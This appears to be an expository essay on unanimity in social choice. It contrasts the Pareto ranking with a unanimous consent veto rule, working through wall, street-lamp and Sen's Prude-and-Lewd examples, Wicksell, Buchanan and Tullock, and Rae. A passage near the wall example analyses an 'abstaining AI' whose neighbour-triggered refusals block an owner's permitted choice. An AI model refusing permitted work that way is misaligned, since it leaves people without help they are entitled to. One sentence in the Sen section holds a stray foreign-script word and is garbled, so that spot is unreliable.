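# Unanimous Consent as a Veto Rule and Pareto as a Social Ranking

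## Ranking outcomes and permitting actions

Unanimity is the agreement of everyone in a group. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have used it both to rank outcomes and to decide which actions are permitted. When it is used to rank outcomes, one state of affairs is better than another if everyone prefers it. Economists call this the Pareto principle, after Vilfredo Pareto, who proposed it at the end of the nineteenth century. When it is used to permit actions, things stay as they are unless everyone affected consents to the change. Each of those people then has a veto, because any one of them can block the change by refusing. Both uses have a long history in economics and law, and some proposals for the design of AI systems now draw on them too.

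The unanimous consent rule and the Pareto ranking are easily confused because both rest on everybody agreeing. They mostly coincide on changes that everyone welcomes, but they differ on changes that somebody dislikes, and these are the majority.

Suppose the owner of a house wants to paint its white outside wall pink, but her neighbour wants it to stay white. Nobody else has a view, and no other colour is available. The Pareto principle does not rank the two colours, because the owner and her neighbour prefer different ones. Under a rule requiring everyone's consent, the wall stays white because the neighbour refuses the owner's proposal. A liberal would object that the owner should decide the colour of her own wall. The example adapts one from *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), in which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen holds that society should let you have pink walls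 even if a majority wants to see them white.

So keeping the wall white breaches the owner's liberty, and yet it does not breach the Pareto principle. Seeing why takes more exact definitions.

### The Pareto ranking

The principle comes in two strengths, which the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin sets out with care. In the weak version, as Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, states it, only unanimous strict preference counts: outcome x is better than outcome y if every single person strictly prefers x. In the strong version it is enough that everyone likes x at least as much as y and at least one person strictly prefers it. (The strong version also treats two outcomes as equally good if everyone is indifferent between them.) In symbols, with x ≻ᵢ y for "person i strictly prefers x to y" and x ≿ᵢ y for "person i likes x at least as much as y":

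- Weak: x is better than y if x ≻ᵢ y for every person i.
- Strong: x is better than y if x ≿ᵢ y for every person i, and x ≻ⱼ y for at least one person j.

The names can mislead, because the strong version ranks more pairs of outcomes than the weak one. If the neighbour did not care about colours at all, the weak version would still not rank pink against white, because he does not strictly prefer pink, but the strong version would rank pink above white.

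A Pareto improvement is a change that at least one person prefers and nobody disprefers. An outcome is Pareto-efficient (many economists write "Pareto-optimal") when no available change from it would be a Pareto improvement. In the wall case, white and pink are both efficient, since any move from either one makes somebody unhappy. It is normal to have more than one efficient outcome. In *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat it as central to the approach that nobody can pick out a single "most efficient" situation.

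The Pareto ranking is therefore incomplete, since it leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. How many depends on the number of people. If two people each strictly prefer either pink or white, their preferences can combine in four ways, and the Pareto ranking orders the colours in two of them. With ten people there are 1,024 combinations, and it still orders the colours in only two, when all ten prefer pink and when all ten prefer white.

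Economists accepted this because calling pink better on the whole would require someone to judge that the owner's pleasure outweighs the neighbour's annoyance, and Lionel Robbins had argued in the 1930s that nobody can strictly compare two people's happiness in that way. Pedro Schwartz, who tells this history in a 2015 column for Econlib, an economics website, points out that the criterion also ignores how gains are distributed. A change that enriches only a billionaire and leaves everybody else where they were counts as an improvement.

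The Pareto ranking leaves pink and white unranked, which is different from a tie. Suppose the paint shop offers the owner a £20 voucher if she buys pink, and the neighbour does not care about the voucher. If pink and white had been tied, the voucher would put pink ahead. But the neighbour still prefers white, so the two options remain unranked.

Nor is it a prohibition, and most of the confusion between the two uses of unanimity starts here. Buchanan and Tullock, in their chapter on *The Rule of Unanimity*, observe that the economist who stops at the Pareto criterion does not normally call action beyond it undesirable, but is "simply silent on such matters." That leaves room for somebody else to speak. A liberal can say that the owner is decisive about her wall, meaning that her preference between white and pink settles how society must rank them, and nothing in the Pareto ranking contradicts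 her. (Sen went on to prove that liberty and the Pareto ranking can collide outright, though it takes a more complicated set of preferences than these.)

### The consent rule

A consent rule governs actions. It permits a change from the status quo only if every affected person agrees. The status quo, also called the baseline or default, is the outcome that stands when nobody has approved a change.

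Suppose for a moment that people answer honestly, and agree to a change unless they would rather keep the status quo. Call the status quo s. The rule then permits these outcomes:

C(s) = { x : x ≿ᵢ s for every affected person i }

If "affected" includes everyone, the set contains s itself, every Pareto improvement on s, and anything that everyone finds exactly as good as s. To that extent the rule and the ranking match, and Buchanan and Tullock make the same connection when they write that a change can definitely be shown to increase total welfare only if all persons agree. But they warn that using unanimous support to test an economist's claim that a change benefits everyone is different from choosing unanimity as a group's decision rule.

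In the wall example, the set of Pareto-efficient outcomes is {white, pink} whatever colour the wall is today, but C(white) contains only white and C(pink) contains only pink. When the Pareto ranking does not rank the status quo against an alternative, the consent rule always keeps the status quo. To do this, the rule needs a status quo, an act of agreeing or refusing, and a list of the people whose agreement counts, none of which appear in the ranking.

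*Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (Munger and Vanberg, 2021) opens with a remark by Clark Kerr, a president of the University of California: "The status quo is the only solution that cannot be vetoed." The paper illustrates the resulting bias with a two-thirds rule. If two of five voters prefer the status quo and three prefer an alternative, the status quo stands, because three is short of two-thirds. If everyone's preferences were reversed, a rule that treated the options alike would reverse the result too, but the status quo stands again because only two voters now want the alternative. Unanimity has the same bias in a more extreme form. The white wall stays white whether its owner wants white and the neighbour wants pink, or the other way round. The Pareto ranking does not have this bias, because it does not depend on which outcome came first.

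Critics of unanimity rules complain that they give undue power to whoever prefers the status quo. Munger and Vanberg accept that the challenge is serious, but reply that the critics must then provide a standard for judging whether a status quo is legitimate that does not itself depend on agreement. Buchanan doubted that anyone had one. I think the liberal believes she does, at least for decisions about a person's own walls.

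The political scientist Douglas Rae went further than the critics. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), Rae concluded that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible, and cited with approval the view that "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government action." The wall is a small example. It must have some colour, and whichever it has, one of the two people lives with an outcome they never agreed to. A consent rule cannot prevent this, but it determines which person has to accept that outcome, based on how things were before.

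A preference is a state of mind, whereas consent is something a person does. Mongin insists on this distinction and illustrates it with an election. Every voter might vote for candidate X, typically for strategic reasons, although some prefer Z and some prefer W. The Pareto principle does not apply, because the voters' preferences are not unanimous even though their votes are. A person can also refuse consent to a change they would benefit from in order to get better terms, which makes them a holdout. Suppose the neighbour secretly likes pink but refuses, hoping that the owner will pay him to give in. Painting the wall pink would then be a Pareto improvement, but the consent rule keeps it white.

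Buchanan still required people to actually consent because, as Munger and Vanberg explain, he held that preferences emerge only in the process of choosing, and that even if they existed beforehand, no outside expert could know them. On that view, a claim that everyone would benefit is a guess until everyone has agreed. This is a good argument against trusting the expert, but it does less to show that a "no" is always sincere.

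### Who counts as affected

Under a consent rule, someone has to decide whose consent is required, because anyone on that list can stop the painting by objecting. The Pareto ranking also covers some population, but its strong version can safely cover everyone alive. A stranger with no preference about the wall doesn't change the ranking, and a stranger who objects only leaves painting and not painting unranked.

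Roman law had a maxim that what touches all should be approved by all, and democratic theorists have taken up the idea. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren 2017) bases it on the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. A say is much weaker than a veto, but both depend on what "affect" means, and two answers matter here.

A change may affect someone's interests, as when the paint fumes make the neighbour ill or the scaffolding blocks his door. It may also affect someone merely because they mind it, as when the neighbour dislikes pink but his health, income and access are unchanged. Green (1994), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, traces the distinction to John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to be free to do as they please so long as they do not damage the interests of others.

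A neighbour who merely dislikes pink has no veto over the owner's painting if only interests count, but he has one if minding counts, and so does anyone else who minds. The colour of one's own wall is a private choice, meaning one that on a liberal view belongs to one person. A preference about how someone else makes a private choice is a nosy preference. Sen's paper uses the word, spelled "nosey", for a community that wants to dictate whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Counting everyone who minds as affected therefore gives everyone with a nosy preference against a change a veto over it.

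When many neighbours each hold a veto, the owner is likely to be blocked even if few of them dislike pink. Suppose the owner has 49 neighbours, and each has a 5 per cent chance of disliking pink, independently of the rest. The chance that none of them objects is 0.95 to the power of 49, or about 8 per cent, so the owner has about a 92 per cent chance of being blocked.

Economists rarely meant to give anyone a veto over other people's choices, but their usual definitions of utility don't exclude nosy preferences. Chang notes in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) that they generally define a person's utility as the satisfaction of that person's preferences over states of the world. Those states include the colour of somebody else's wall. If a neighbour prefers that an owner not paint her wall pink, the Pareto criterion can't rank the pink wall as an improvement, but a unanimous consent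 rule lets the neighbour stop her from painting it.

Restricting the list to interests is harder than it looks, because other people's tastes can affect a person's interests. If enough house-buyers dislike pink, the neighbour's house loses value when the owner paints his wall pink. More generally, Graham argues in *Are All Preferences Nosy?* that any ground for excluding nosy preferences must appeal partly to the consequences of acting on them, and that some of what makes them objectionable is therefore present in every other preference. Acting on the owner's wish for pink, for example, also has consequences for the neighbour. If Graham is right, nobody can identify a nosy preference just by inspecting it, without already knowing who is entitled to choose the wall's colour.

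"Everyone" can also be read much more narrowly, as only the people who agree to do something together. *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015), an essay in the online forum Liberty Matters, contrasts two kinds of unanimity. Under the first, any number of people who agree on something may go ahead with it, so the owner and a willing house-painter would be enough. Under the second, the whole community must authorise every act. The essay points out that to protect each person with a veto, the community must first forbid everything that lacks unanimous permission. The owner would then need everyone's permission to have the wall painted, even if nobody had objected.

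### The same wall, starting pink

Suppose instead that the wall is already pink, while the people, their preferences and the rule stay the same. The neighbour proposes repainting it white, the owner refuses, and it stays pink. This time the liberal has no complaint. Both people have a veto in both versions, but a veto is only useful to someone who prefers the status quo, and that person is now the owner.

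She cannot change the colour without her neighbour's consent. Suppose green paint comes on the market and she decides she would like green, but the neighbour, who dislikes pink, dislikes green even more. He can refuse, and her wall stays pink. Schwartz describes private property as an owner's veto against the decisions of the rest of society. That veto stops other people from repainting her wall, but she also needs the right to repaint it without their consent.

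An abstaining AI acts only on options to which no affected person objects, and otherwise does nothing. The cases that follow test the claim that such an AI lets people with nosy preferences block other people's private choices, and so breaches liberty while satisfying the Pareto criterion. In the white wall case, which fits the claim exactly, the owner asks the AI to paint the wall, the neighbour objects, and the AI leaves it white. This outcome is Pareto-efficient, but it is not the owner's choice.

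But the fit depends on details missing from the claim. If only damaged interests count, the neighbour's objection doesn't count and the AI paints. If the wall is already pink and the owner is content, the AI protects her by not acting. If the neighbour is a holdout who would actually enjoy a pink wall, the AI's refusal to paint violates the Pareto criterion as well as liberty. And if the owner is free to paint the wall herself, she loses only the AI's help when it refuses.

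## Paying for a street lamp: Wicksell, Buchanan and Tullock on unanimous consent

The consent rule came into modern economics through taxation. Someone who objects to a tax usually objects to the amount, which can be changed, so a refusal need not be final.

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliament require unanimous approval for public spending and vote on each project together with the taxes that would pay for it. Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, explains that Wicksell wanted taxation to be as fair as voluntary exchange, in which nobody pays more for a thing than they believe it is worth. When a parliament votes on taxes and projects separately, its members don't have to weigh each project against the taxes needed to pay for it.

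Suppose a street lamp would cost £90. It is worth £50 to Anna, £40 to Ben and £20 to Carla, who are the only residents of the street. If they split the cost equally, at £30 each, Carla pays £10 more than the lamp is worth to her, so she vetoes it. But if Anna pays £45, Ben £30 and Carla £15, all three gain and all three consent. Their net gains, in pounds, are:

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
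| No lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp, equal taxes | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Lamp, unequal taxes | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Carla objected to a loss of £10, and the unequal taxes compensate her for it. They have the same effect as charging everyone £30 and having Anna give £15 to Carla.

The residents can find taxes that all of them accept whenever the lamp is worth at least as much to them in total as it costs. Here it is worth £110, so if it cost £120, every division of the bill would charge somebody more than the lamp was worth to them. Wicksell therefore took a failure to find any acceptable division as proof, and "the sole possible" proof, that a project was not worth its cost.

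This is how consent became a test for Pareto improvements. Nobody has to estimate what the lamp is worth to Carla, because she will refuse if the tax is more than it is worth to her. Buchanan later called the unanimity rule "the Wicksellian equivalent of a Pareto move", a line that opens the chapter *Consensus, efficiency, and contractarian justification* in *Democracy and Decision* (1993).

The test works only if the winners actually pay the compensation. Nicholas Kaldor formalised a weaker test in 1939, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers from their gains. The equal taxes pass Kaldor's test because Anna gains £20 and Carla loses £10, even if Anna keeps all £20. But Carla is then still £10 worse off and still says no. As Rae observes, hypothetical compensation undoes the connection with consent.

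Wicksell thought that giving every taxpayer a veto would probably enlarge the state, because people would stop opposing useful projects once they knew they would never pay more than they had agreed to. Suppose the lamp were worth £70 to Anna, £25 to Ben and £20 to Carla. If each had to pay £30, Ben and Carla would vote against it, and it would fail even under majority rule. If Anna paid £55, Ben £20 and Carla £15, it would pass unanimously.

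According to *Wicksell, Knut*, an entry on the website Libertarianism.org, Wicksell imagined a parliament that mirrored the population through proportional representation, and he later relaxed his requirement of unanimity to near-unanimity. Thomas lists obstruction by a minority with a veto among the injustices that worried Wicksell.

### External costs and decision costs

Buchanan found Wicksell's book, then untranslated, in a Chicago library in 1948. Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023) quotes him recalling the discovery as one of the most exciting intellectual moments of his career. Fourteen years later, he and Tullock built *The Calculus of Consent* around the unanimity rule.

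Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* applies Wicksell's reasoning to a factory whose smoke dirties nearby houses. If the smoke costs the householders more than it would cost the firm to stop it, everyone can agree to some scheme that taxes the householders and subsidises the firm's smoke-abatement machine. If no such scheme exists, even when agreements cost nothing to arrange, they conclude that the externality (a cost that one party's activity imposes on others) is "only apparent and not real."

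In this scheme the people who breathe the smoke pay for the machine, because the status quo allows the firm to emit smoke. If the status quo were clean air, the firm would have to pay the householders for their consent instead. The unanimity test can show that a deal is available, but who pays whom depends on the status quo.

The same goes for the pink wall. Suppose the owner would pay up to £100 to paint her white wall pink, and the neighbour would accept £60 to put up with it. Any payment between those amounts gets his consent, the wall turns pink, and both of them are better off. So a nosy preference does not always block a private choice under a consent rule, if the people involved can bargain. A liberal would still complain that the owner had to pay for permission to paint her own wall. Buchanan and Tullock's test leaves no room for that complaint, because it defines compensation as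 whatever payment secures agreement, whether the objection is to soot on the laundry or to the colour pink.

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of the book, bases their case for sometimes accepting less than unanimity on two kinds of cost. *External costs* are the costs a person expects to bear because of what other people do. *Decision costs* are the time and effort the person expects to spend reaching agreement. Both depend on how many members of the group must agree before it acts.

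External costs are highest when any single member can act in the group's name. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order road repairs at the expense of all the property-tax payers. Each resident orders too many repairs to his own street, since the others pay most of the bill. As more people have to agree, a person expects fewer decisions to go against him, and when everyone has to agree he expects none, because he can veto them. Decision costs move the other way and rise steeply near unanimity. A person choosing a rule should therefore pick the number K that minimises the total:

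Cᵢ(K) + Dᵢ(K)

where Cᵢ is person i's expected external cost and Dᵢ is the same person's expected decision cost. With invented figures for a member of a ten-household street, the calculation might look like this:

| Households that must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| 6 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| 8 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

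On these figures the best rule requires eight households to agree. A simple majority has no special standing in this calculation, and Buchanan and Tullock say that 51 per cent does not seem much preferable to 49. The best rule also depends on what is being decided. Where a decision could confiscate someone's property, external costs stay high until nearly everyone has to agree, so a rational person would want a rule close to unanimity.

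The zero in the last row leaves out the cost to Anna when Carla vetoes the lamp and leaves her in the dark, though this is surely a cost of somebody else's action. Buchanan and Tullock count it as a decision cost, along with other bargains that people never make. That classification is legitimate, but it makes "unanimity reduces external costs to zero" sound more impressive than it is, since the cost of being blocked is still counted under decision costs.

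### Choosing rules and deciding under them

Buchanan and Tullock argue that when unanimity takes too much time and effort for everyday decisions, people can still consent unanimously to a rule that does not require it. Anna, Ben and Carla might all agree to decide about lamps, drains and paving by majority vote. Each expects to lose some votes without knowing which, but may expect to lose less overall than by arguing over every item until all three agree.

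In this argument, each person compares their own expected gains when they are in the majority with their own expected losses when they are not, so no one has to weigh Anna's happiness against Carla's. Buchanan and Tullock accept that some decisions under the agreed rule will fail the Pareto test. For example, Carla may have to pay £30 for a lamp worth £20 to her, even though she gladly agreed to the rule.

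Critics often miss the difference between requiring unanimity to choose a constitution and requiring it for ordinary politics. Georg Vanberg, in *Was Nobel Laureate James Buchanan really opposed to democracy?* (2017), answers the charge that Buchanan wanted to give every person a veto on government action. On Vanberg's reading, Buchanan asked for unanimity only in choosing the constitution, and expected the people choosing it to reject unanimity for ordinary politics because that would make ordinary politics impossible.

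The argument depends on people not knowing which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock say that it has little relevance to a society sharply divided into classes or ethnic groups, where people can predict who will form the winning coalition. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale for anyone with unusual tastes. An owner who already knows that she likes pink, on a street where everyone else likes white, has no reason to accept majority rule on wall colour.

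She might look for protection in the near-unanimity that Buchanan and Tullock recommend for changes to property rights. Whether it protects her depends on whether her choice of colour is a collective decision. If she already has the right to choose, nobody can take it away without her consent. But if painting counts as a collective decision, near-unanimity protects the neighbours against her.

Under collective unanimity, as the 2015 Liberty Matters essay on Buchanan describes it, every act is forbidden until everybody allows it. The essay connects this to economists' concern with externalities at the time, since nobody can make anyone else worse off if nobody may do anything. It contrasts this with the political philosopher Anthony de Jasay's view that all acts are allowed at first and people deal with the side effects by convention and agreement.

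Some of what Buchanan and Tullock wrote supports this reading. They say that a person can be sure of never bearing costs from other people's actions only if unanimity applies to "all decisions, public and private", which would include the colour of a wall. Elsewhere, though, they begin with private owners who already hold rights, such as drilling rights over a shared oil pool, and ask which activities those owners would hand over to collective decision. If owners start with rights, the wall's owner can paint it until she agrees to a rule against doing so. The two starting points give opposite answers about the wall, and the unanimity rule provides no basis for choosing between them.

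### A tie in the ranking

When people disagree, the consent rule keeps the status quo. A social ranking can instead treat the disputed options as equally good. Sen's *Pareto-extension rule* does this by keeping the Pareto ranking and adding a tie between any two options on which two people have opposite strict preferences.

The rule's ties don't work like ordinary equalities, such as equal weights. In the lamp example, everyone prefers the lamp with unequal taxes to no lamp, so the rule ranks it higher. The lamp with equal taxes ties with no lamp, because Carla disagrees with Anna and Ben. It also ties with the lamp with unequal taxes, because Anna prefers the equal taxes and Carla the unequal ones. If these ties were ordinary equalities, the lamp with unequal taxes would also have to tie with no lamp, but the rule ranks it higher. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*,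 compare the rule with the strong Pareto rule, which leaves the same pairs unranked and so avoids the false equalities.

Rules of this kind give individuals considerable power, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969–70. His starting point was Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow had shown that a method for combining people's rankings into one social ranking must make somebody a dictator if it meets these conditions:

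- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It ranks any two options by looking only at how people rank those two.
- It ranks x above y whenever everyone strictly prefers x to y.
- The social ranking is complete (it compares every pair of options) and transitive, ties included.

Gibbard relaxed the last condition so that only strict preference had to be transitive, which permits the odd ties in the lamp example. The conditions then imply an *oligarchy* instead of a dictator. If all members of the oligarchy strictly prefer x to y, society must rank x above y, whatever anyone else thinks, and if even one member does, society cannot rank y above x. Under the Pareto-extension rule, everyone belongs to the oligarchy. Sen reported the theorem in a note to his 1970 paper on the Paretian liberal, but Gibbard's paper was not published until 2014.

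Relaxing the conditions further does not always eliminate vetoes. Blair and Pollak (1982) required only that the social ranking contain no cycles of strict preference, such as x above y, y above z and z above x. They found that when there are more options than people, someone must still have a veto over a certain number of pairs of options, and that as the number of options grows, the share of all pairs that a single person can veto approaches 100 per cent.

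In this literature, a "veto" is the power to stop society from ranking one option strictly above another. This power does not favour the status quo. Carla can stop society from ranking the lamp with equal taxes above no lamp, and Anna can stop the reverse ranking. The two options tie, and based on the tie alone, an official could choose either. Under the consent rule, however, the street stays dark if Carla refuses the lamp, and Anna's objection has no effect.

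Gibbard thought that giving everyone this power was a terrible way to govern, because "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy." Paralysis follows only if a further rule forbids society to act unless one option is strictly better. Without that rule, society can act but has very little guidance. Duddy and Piggins suggest a softer alternative, in which it can be true to some degree that society prefers one option to another. Two of the three residents prefer the lamp with equal taxes to no lamp, so it is true to degree 2/3 that society prefers it. Carla alone can keep the degree below 1 but cannot reduce it to 0.

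### How a street can stay dark against everyone's wishes

The Pareto ranking puts the lamp with unequal taxes above no lamp. A unanimous consent rule can still leave the street without one, and one reason is that a resident may hold out for better terms.

The lamp is worth £20 more than it costs, and the residents have to divide that gain. Suppose each of them refuses any plan that leaves them less than £10 better off. Anna then offers at most £40, Ben £30 and Carla £10. Their offers total £80, but the lamp costs £90, so nobody builds it. All three would have been better off with taxes of £45, £30 and £15. Wicksell's test would wrongly treat their failure to agree as proof that the lamp was not worth having.

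Buchanan and Tullock recognize that unanimity rewards stubbornness. Each voter, they write, has a monopoly of an essential resource, his own consent, and can try to obtain the entire benefit of the agreement for himself. They are less consistent about whether voters will eventually agree. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* they think it likely that agreement "would normally be almost impossible." Two chapters later, in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they argue that any number of rational bargainers will eventually reach an efficient outcome, because everyone has a reason to keep talking as long as a mutual gain remains.

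The evidence they cite for this optimism comes from laboratory experiments with two-person bargains, which is weak evidence about a street of fifty households. Even if they are right, the time spent bargaining may outweigh the gain from an efficient outcome. If residents give up evenings worth £25 to them to argue over a gain of £20, they get their lamp but end up worse off than if nobody had proposed it. Buchanan and Tullock make this point, and it is their main reason for departing from unanimity.

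A small departure from unanimity can help a great deal. Some American towns, they report, had a "20 per cent protest rule" for exceptions to the zoning code, under which an exception failed only if a fifth of the nearby property owners objected. With 20 owners, a holdout would need three allies to block an exception. A lone objector would have a reason to accept a reasonable payment, because he would risk ending up with nothing if he refused.

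Votes can also fail to reflect preferences when nobody is bargaining. *Consensus, efficiency, and contractarian justification* argues that people in a large group have little reason to vote for the outcome they prefer, even under a unanimity rule, because a single vote so rarely matters. If a thousand people must all agree, Carla's "yes" makes a difference only if the other 999 also say yes, so she may as well use her vote to make a point.

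A consent rule can also ask for too much agreement. So far a plan has only had to be "better than nothing", meaning at least as good as the status quo for everyone. A "best of all" version would require everyone to find the plan at least as good as every other plan available, and so would permit only these options:

{ x : x ≿ᵢ y for every person i and every available option y }

Suppose a charity offers Anna and Ben a free lamp. Anna ranks amber first, white second and no lamp last. Ben ranks white first, amber second and no lamp last. Both colours are permissible on the "better than nothing" version of the rule. Neither is permissible on the "best of all" version, because each colour is somebody's second choice, so the status quo stands and they get no lamp, the outcome both like least. Neither is a holdout, since both answered honestly. The problem is that they were asked whether each colour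 was their first choice, when they should have been asked whether it was better than no lamp.

The "best of all" version does even worse when the lamp costs money. Anyone who pays something would prefer a plan in which they paid less, so if every division of the £90 is an available option, no plan that funds the lamp can be every resident's favourite.

The "better than nothing" version also has a weakness, because it permits both colours without choosing between them. If someone proposes amber first, Ben is better off accepting than staying in the dark. But the amber lamp is then the status quo, and Anna can veto a change to white. So whoever makes the first proposal has an advantage. The same could happen in the scheme for maintaining a beach that Buchanan describes in *How should Common-Access Facilities be Financed?* The community votes unanimously on a first amount of maintenance and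 the taxes to pay for it, then on a further amount, and so on until it has settled both the quantity and the tax shares. Every step can be a Pareto improvement, but the division of the gains depends on which proposals came first.

### Rae's objection

Holdouts make consent expensive, but if doing nothing is also a choice, as Rae held, universal consent is unattainable at any price.

The outcome under a unanimity rule depends on what happens by default when people disagree. Suppose the residents have had their lamp for a year, and it needs money every year to stay lit. Carla no longer wants it, and no new division of the taxes would satisfy all three. If existing policy continues until everybody agrees to end it, the lamp stays lit and Carla keeps paying. Rae notes that Wicksell's scheme instead requires unanimity to sustain spending as well as to increase it, so Carla can refuse to renew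 the tax, and Anna and Ben lose their lamp. Both are called consent rules, but each leaves somebody with an outcome they refused. A compromise such as dimming the lamp doesn't avoid the problem, because it is one more option that excludes the others.

A defender of consent can reply that Anna has no claim to a lamp, so leaving her in the dark does not require her permission. This reply is reasonable when a stranger declines to buy her a lamp, but it is harder to defend when a government could light the street and has a policy of not doing so, and Rae is writing about governments. The two sides disagree about whether the status quo needs a justification, and a rule that takes the status quo as given cannot settle that.

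Requiring unanimous consent only for the constitution does not help either. People must live under some rules while they discuss which rules to adopt, and one of them may refuse every proposal. Buchanan and Tullock see that deciding how to decide leads to an infinite regress, but they set the issue aside and assume "without elaboration" that unanimity holds at the final stage.

Rae also criticizes near-unanimity, arguing that once a single person can lose, the rule no longer guarantees that nobody lives under a decision they refused, and in that respect does not differ in kind from majority rule or even dictatorship. He is right about the guarantee, but Buchanan and Tullock were counting expected costs, and by that measure a rule under which a person loses one vote in a hundred is much better than one under which they lose forty. Rae acknowledges that other rules also pass up changes that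 everyone would welcome.

In his bluntest example, a strict consent rule entitles him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat rather than feed your sick child, unless he chooses to part with it. Compensation solved the lamp problem because Anna had money and something to gain, but a parent with nothing to offer cannot buy anyone's consent. Thomas reports that Wicksell also wanted confiscatory inheritance taxes to give people a more equal start, which suggests he saw the difficulty. But a parliament bound by unanimity would probably not have passed those taxes if the heirs had a vote.

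Tullock replied in the same year with *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"* (1975), which defends the market as a close approximation to Pareto efficiency wherever externalities are trivial, which he takes to be the common case. On redistribution, he cites Harold Hochman and James Rodgers's *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969). It argues that if rich people care about the poor, some transfers make both better off and so could win everyone's consent. Tullock adds that most redistribution in modern welfare states moves money within the middle class, and relatively little goes from the wealthy to the poor.

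These points reduce the practical disadvantage of requiring consent, since some of what Rae wanted might pass unanimously, and majority rule may do less for the poor than he hoped. But they do not make universal consent attainable. Redistribution by consent also depends on the donor's preferences. If the man with twenty-seven fur coats would rather keep a coat than see the child fed, taking it from him is not a Pareto improvement, and the consent rule lets him keep it.

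## Sen's two readers and one book

One person's right, such as the right to keep a fur coat or paint a wall pink, cannot by itself conflict with the Pareto ranking, because the ranking does not order options that people disagree about. In 1970 Sen proved that the rights of two people together can conflict with it.

His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel over which Penguin Books had stood trial for obscenity ten years earlier. Two people might read it, and later writers call them Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read the book. If somebody must, he would rather do it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy it even more if Prude had to, and he would hate the book to go unread. They rank the three possible outcomes as follows:

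| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| First | No one reads | Prude reads |
| Second | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Third | Lewd reads | No one reads |

A liberal would let each man decide about his own reading. Prude is then decisive between "no one reads" and "Prude reads", and Lewd is decisive between "no one reads" and "Lewd reads". Adding the Pareto principle gives three social rankings:

- "No one reads" is better than "Prude reads", because Prude prefers not to read.
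- "Lewd reads" is better than "no one reads", because Lewd wants to read.
- "Prude reads" is better than "Lewd reads", because both men prefer it.

These form a cycle. Whichever outcome society picks, one of the other two is better.

If both men exercise their rights, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it. Yet both would rather that Prude read it. Since Prude doesn't want to read the book and Lewd does, that shared preference comes entirely from Prude's wish to keep Lewd from reading it and Lewd's wish that Prude would.

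In a comment on Holbo's (2009) blog post *Lewd and Prude*, the political theorist Jacob Levy takes Sen's example as a useful warning about a popular kind of liberalism, which holds that everyone will be better off if people mind their own business and take on only voluntary obligations. Levy points out that this view depends on an unstated assumption that people's preferences, as well as their actions, concern only themselves.

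### The theorem

Sen's theorem covers every method of combining people's rankings into a social ranking, provided that the social ranking always has a best option, meaning one at least as good as every other option available. Sen proved that no such method can meet all three of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain:* the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Weak Pareto:* if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
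- *Minimal liberalism:* at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options, whichever of the two they prefer.

Minimal liberalism is a weak condition. The options are complete descriptions of society, so a full right to choose your own sleeping position would cover a great many pairs, one for each way the rest of the world might be. Sen's condition requires only that two people each be decisive over one pair. Itتحتاج two people because a dictatorship, which makes one person decisive over every pair, would satisfy a one-person version along with the other conditions.

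To prove the theorem, suppose first that the two pairs share one option, x. Person 1 is decisive between x and y, and person 2 is decisive between x and z. Because the domain is unrestricted, the method must be able to handle these rankings:

- Person 1: x, then y, then z.
- Person 2: y, then z, then x.
- Everyone else: any ranking that puts y above z.

Society must rank x above y because person 1 does, y above z because everybody does, and z above x because person 2 does. This gives the cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x, so there is no best option, and the method has failed. Sen's book example is this proof with x as "no one reads", y as "Prude reads" and z as "Lewd reads".

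If the two people are decisive over the same pair, the method contradicts itself whenever they disagree about it. If their pairs have no option in common, the cycle has four steps. Suppose person 1 is decisive between x and y, and person 2 between z and w. Let person 1 rank the options w, x, y, z from best to worst, and person 2 rank them y, z, w, x, while everyone else puts w above x and y above z. The two rights give x ≻ y and z ≻ w, and unanimity gives y ≻ z and w ≻ x, so once again every option is worse than some other.

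The proof does not need two of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. The first is that the social ranking be transitive. A society could rank x above y and y above z but treat x and z as equally good, which violates transitivity but still leaves x as a best option. The second is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

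So relaxing Arrow's conditions does not avoid Sen's theorem. The Pareto-extension rule, which gives up full transitivity, meets the first two of Sen's conditions and therefore fails the third. It ties "no one reads" with each of the other outcomes, because the two men disagree about both comparisons, and it puts "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads". The resulting ranking has two best outcomes and no cycle, but neither man is decisive about his own reading.

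If society gave up the requirement of a best option and just followed the three rankings whenever it had to choose between two outcomes, it would have no instructions for choosing among all three. Suppose it picked "Prude reads". If Lewd then left town, making "Lewd reads" impossible, society would have to switch to "no one reads", although nothing about the two remaining outcomes had changed. The impossibility also returns if we take a right or a unanimous preference to rule out the worse outcome whenever the better one is available, since that would rule out all three.

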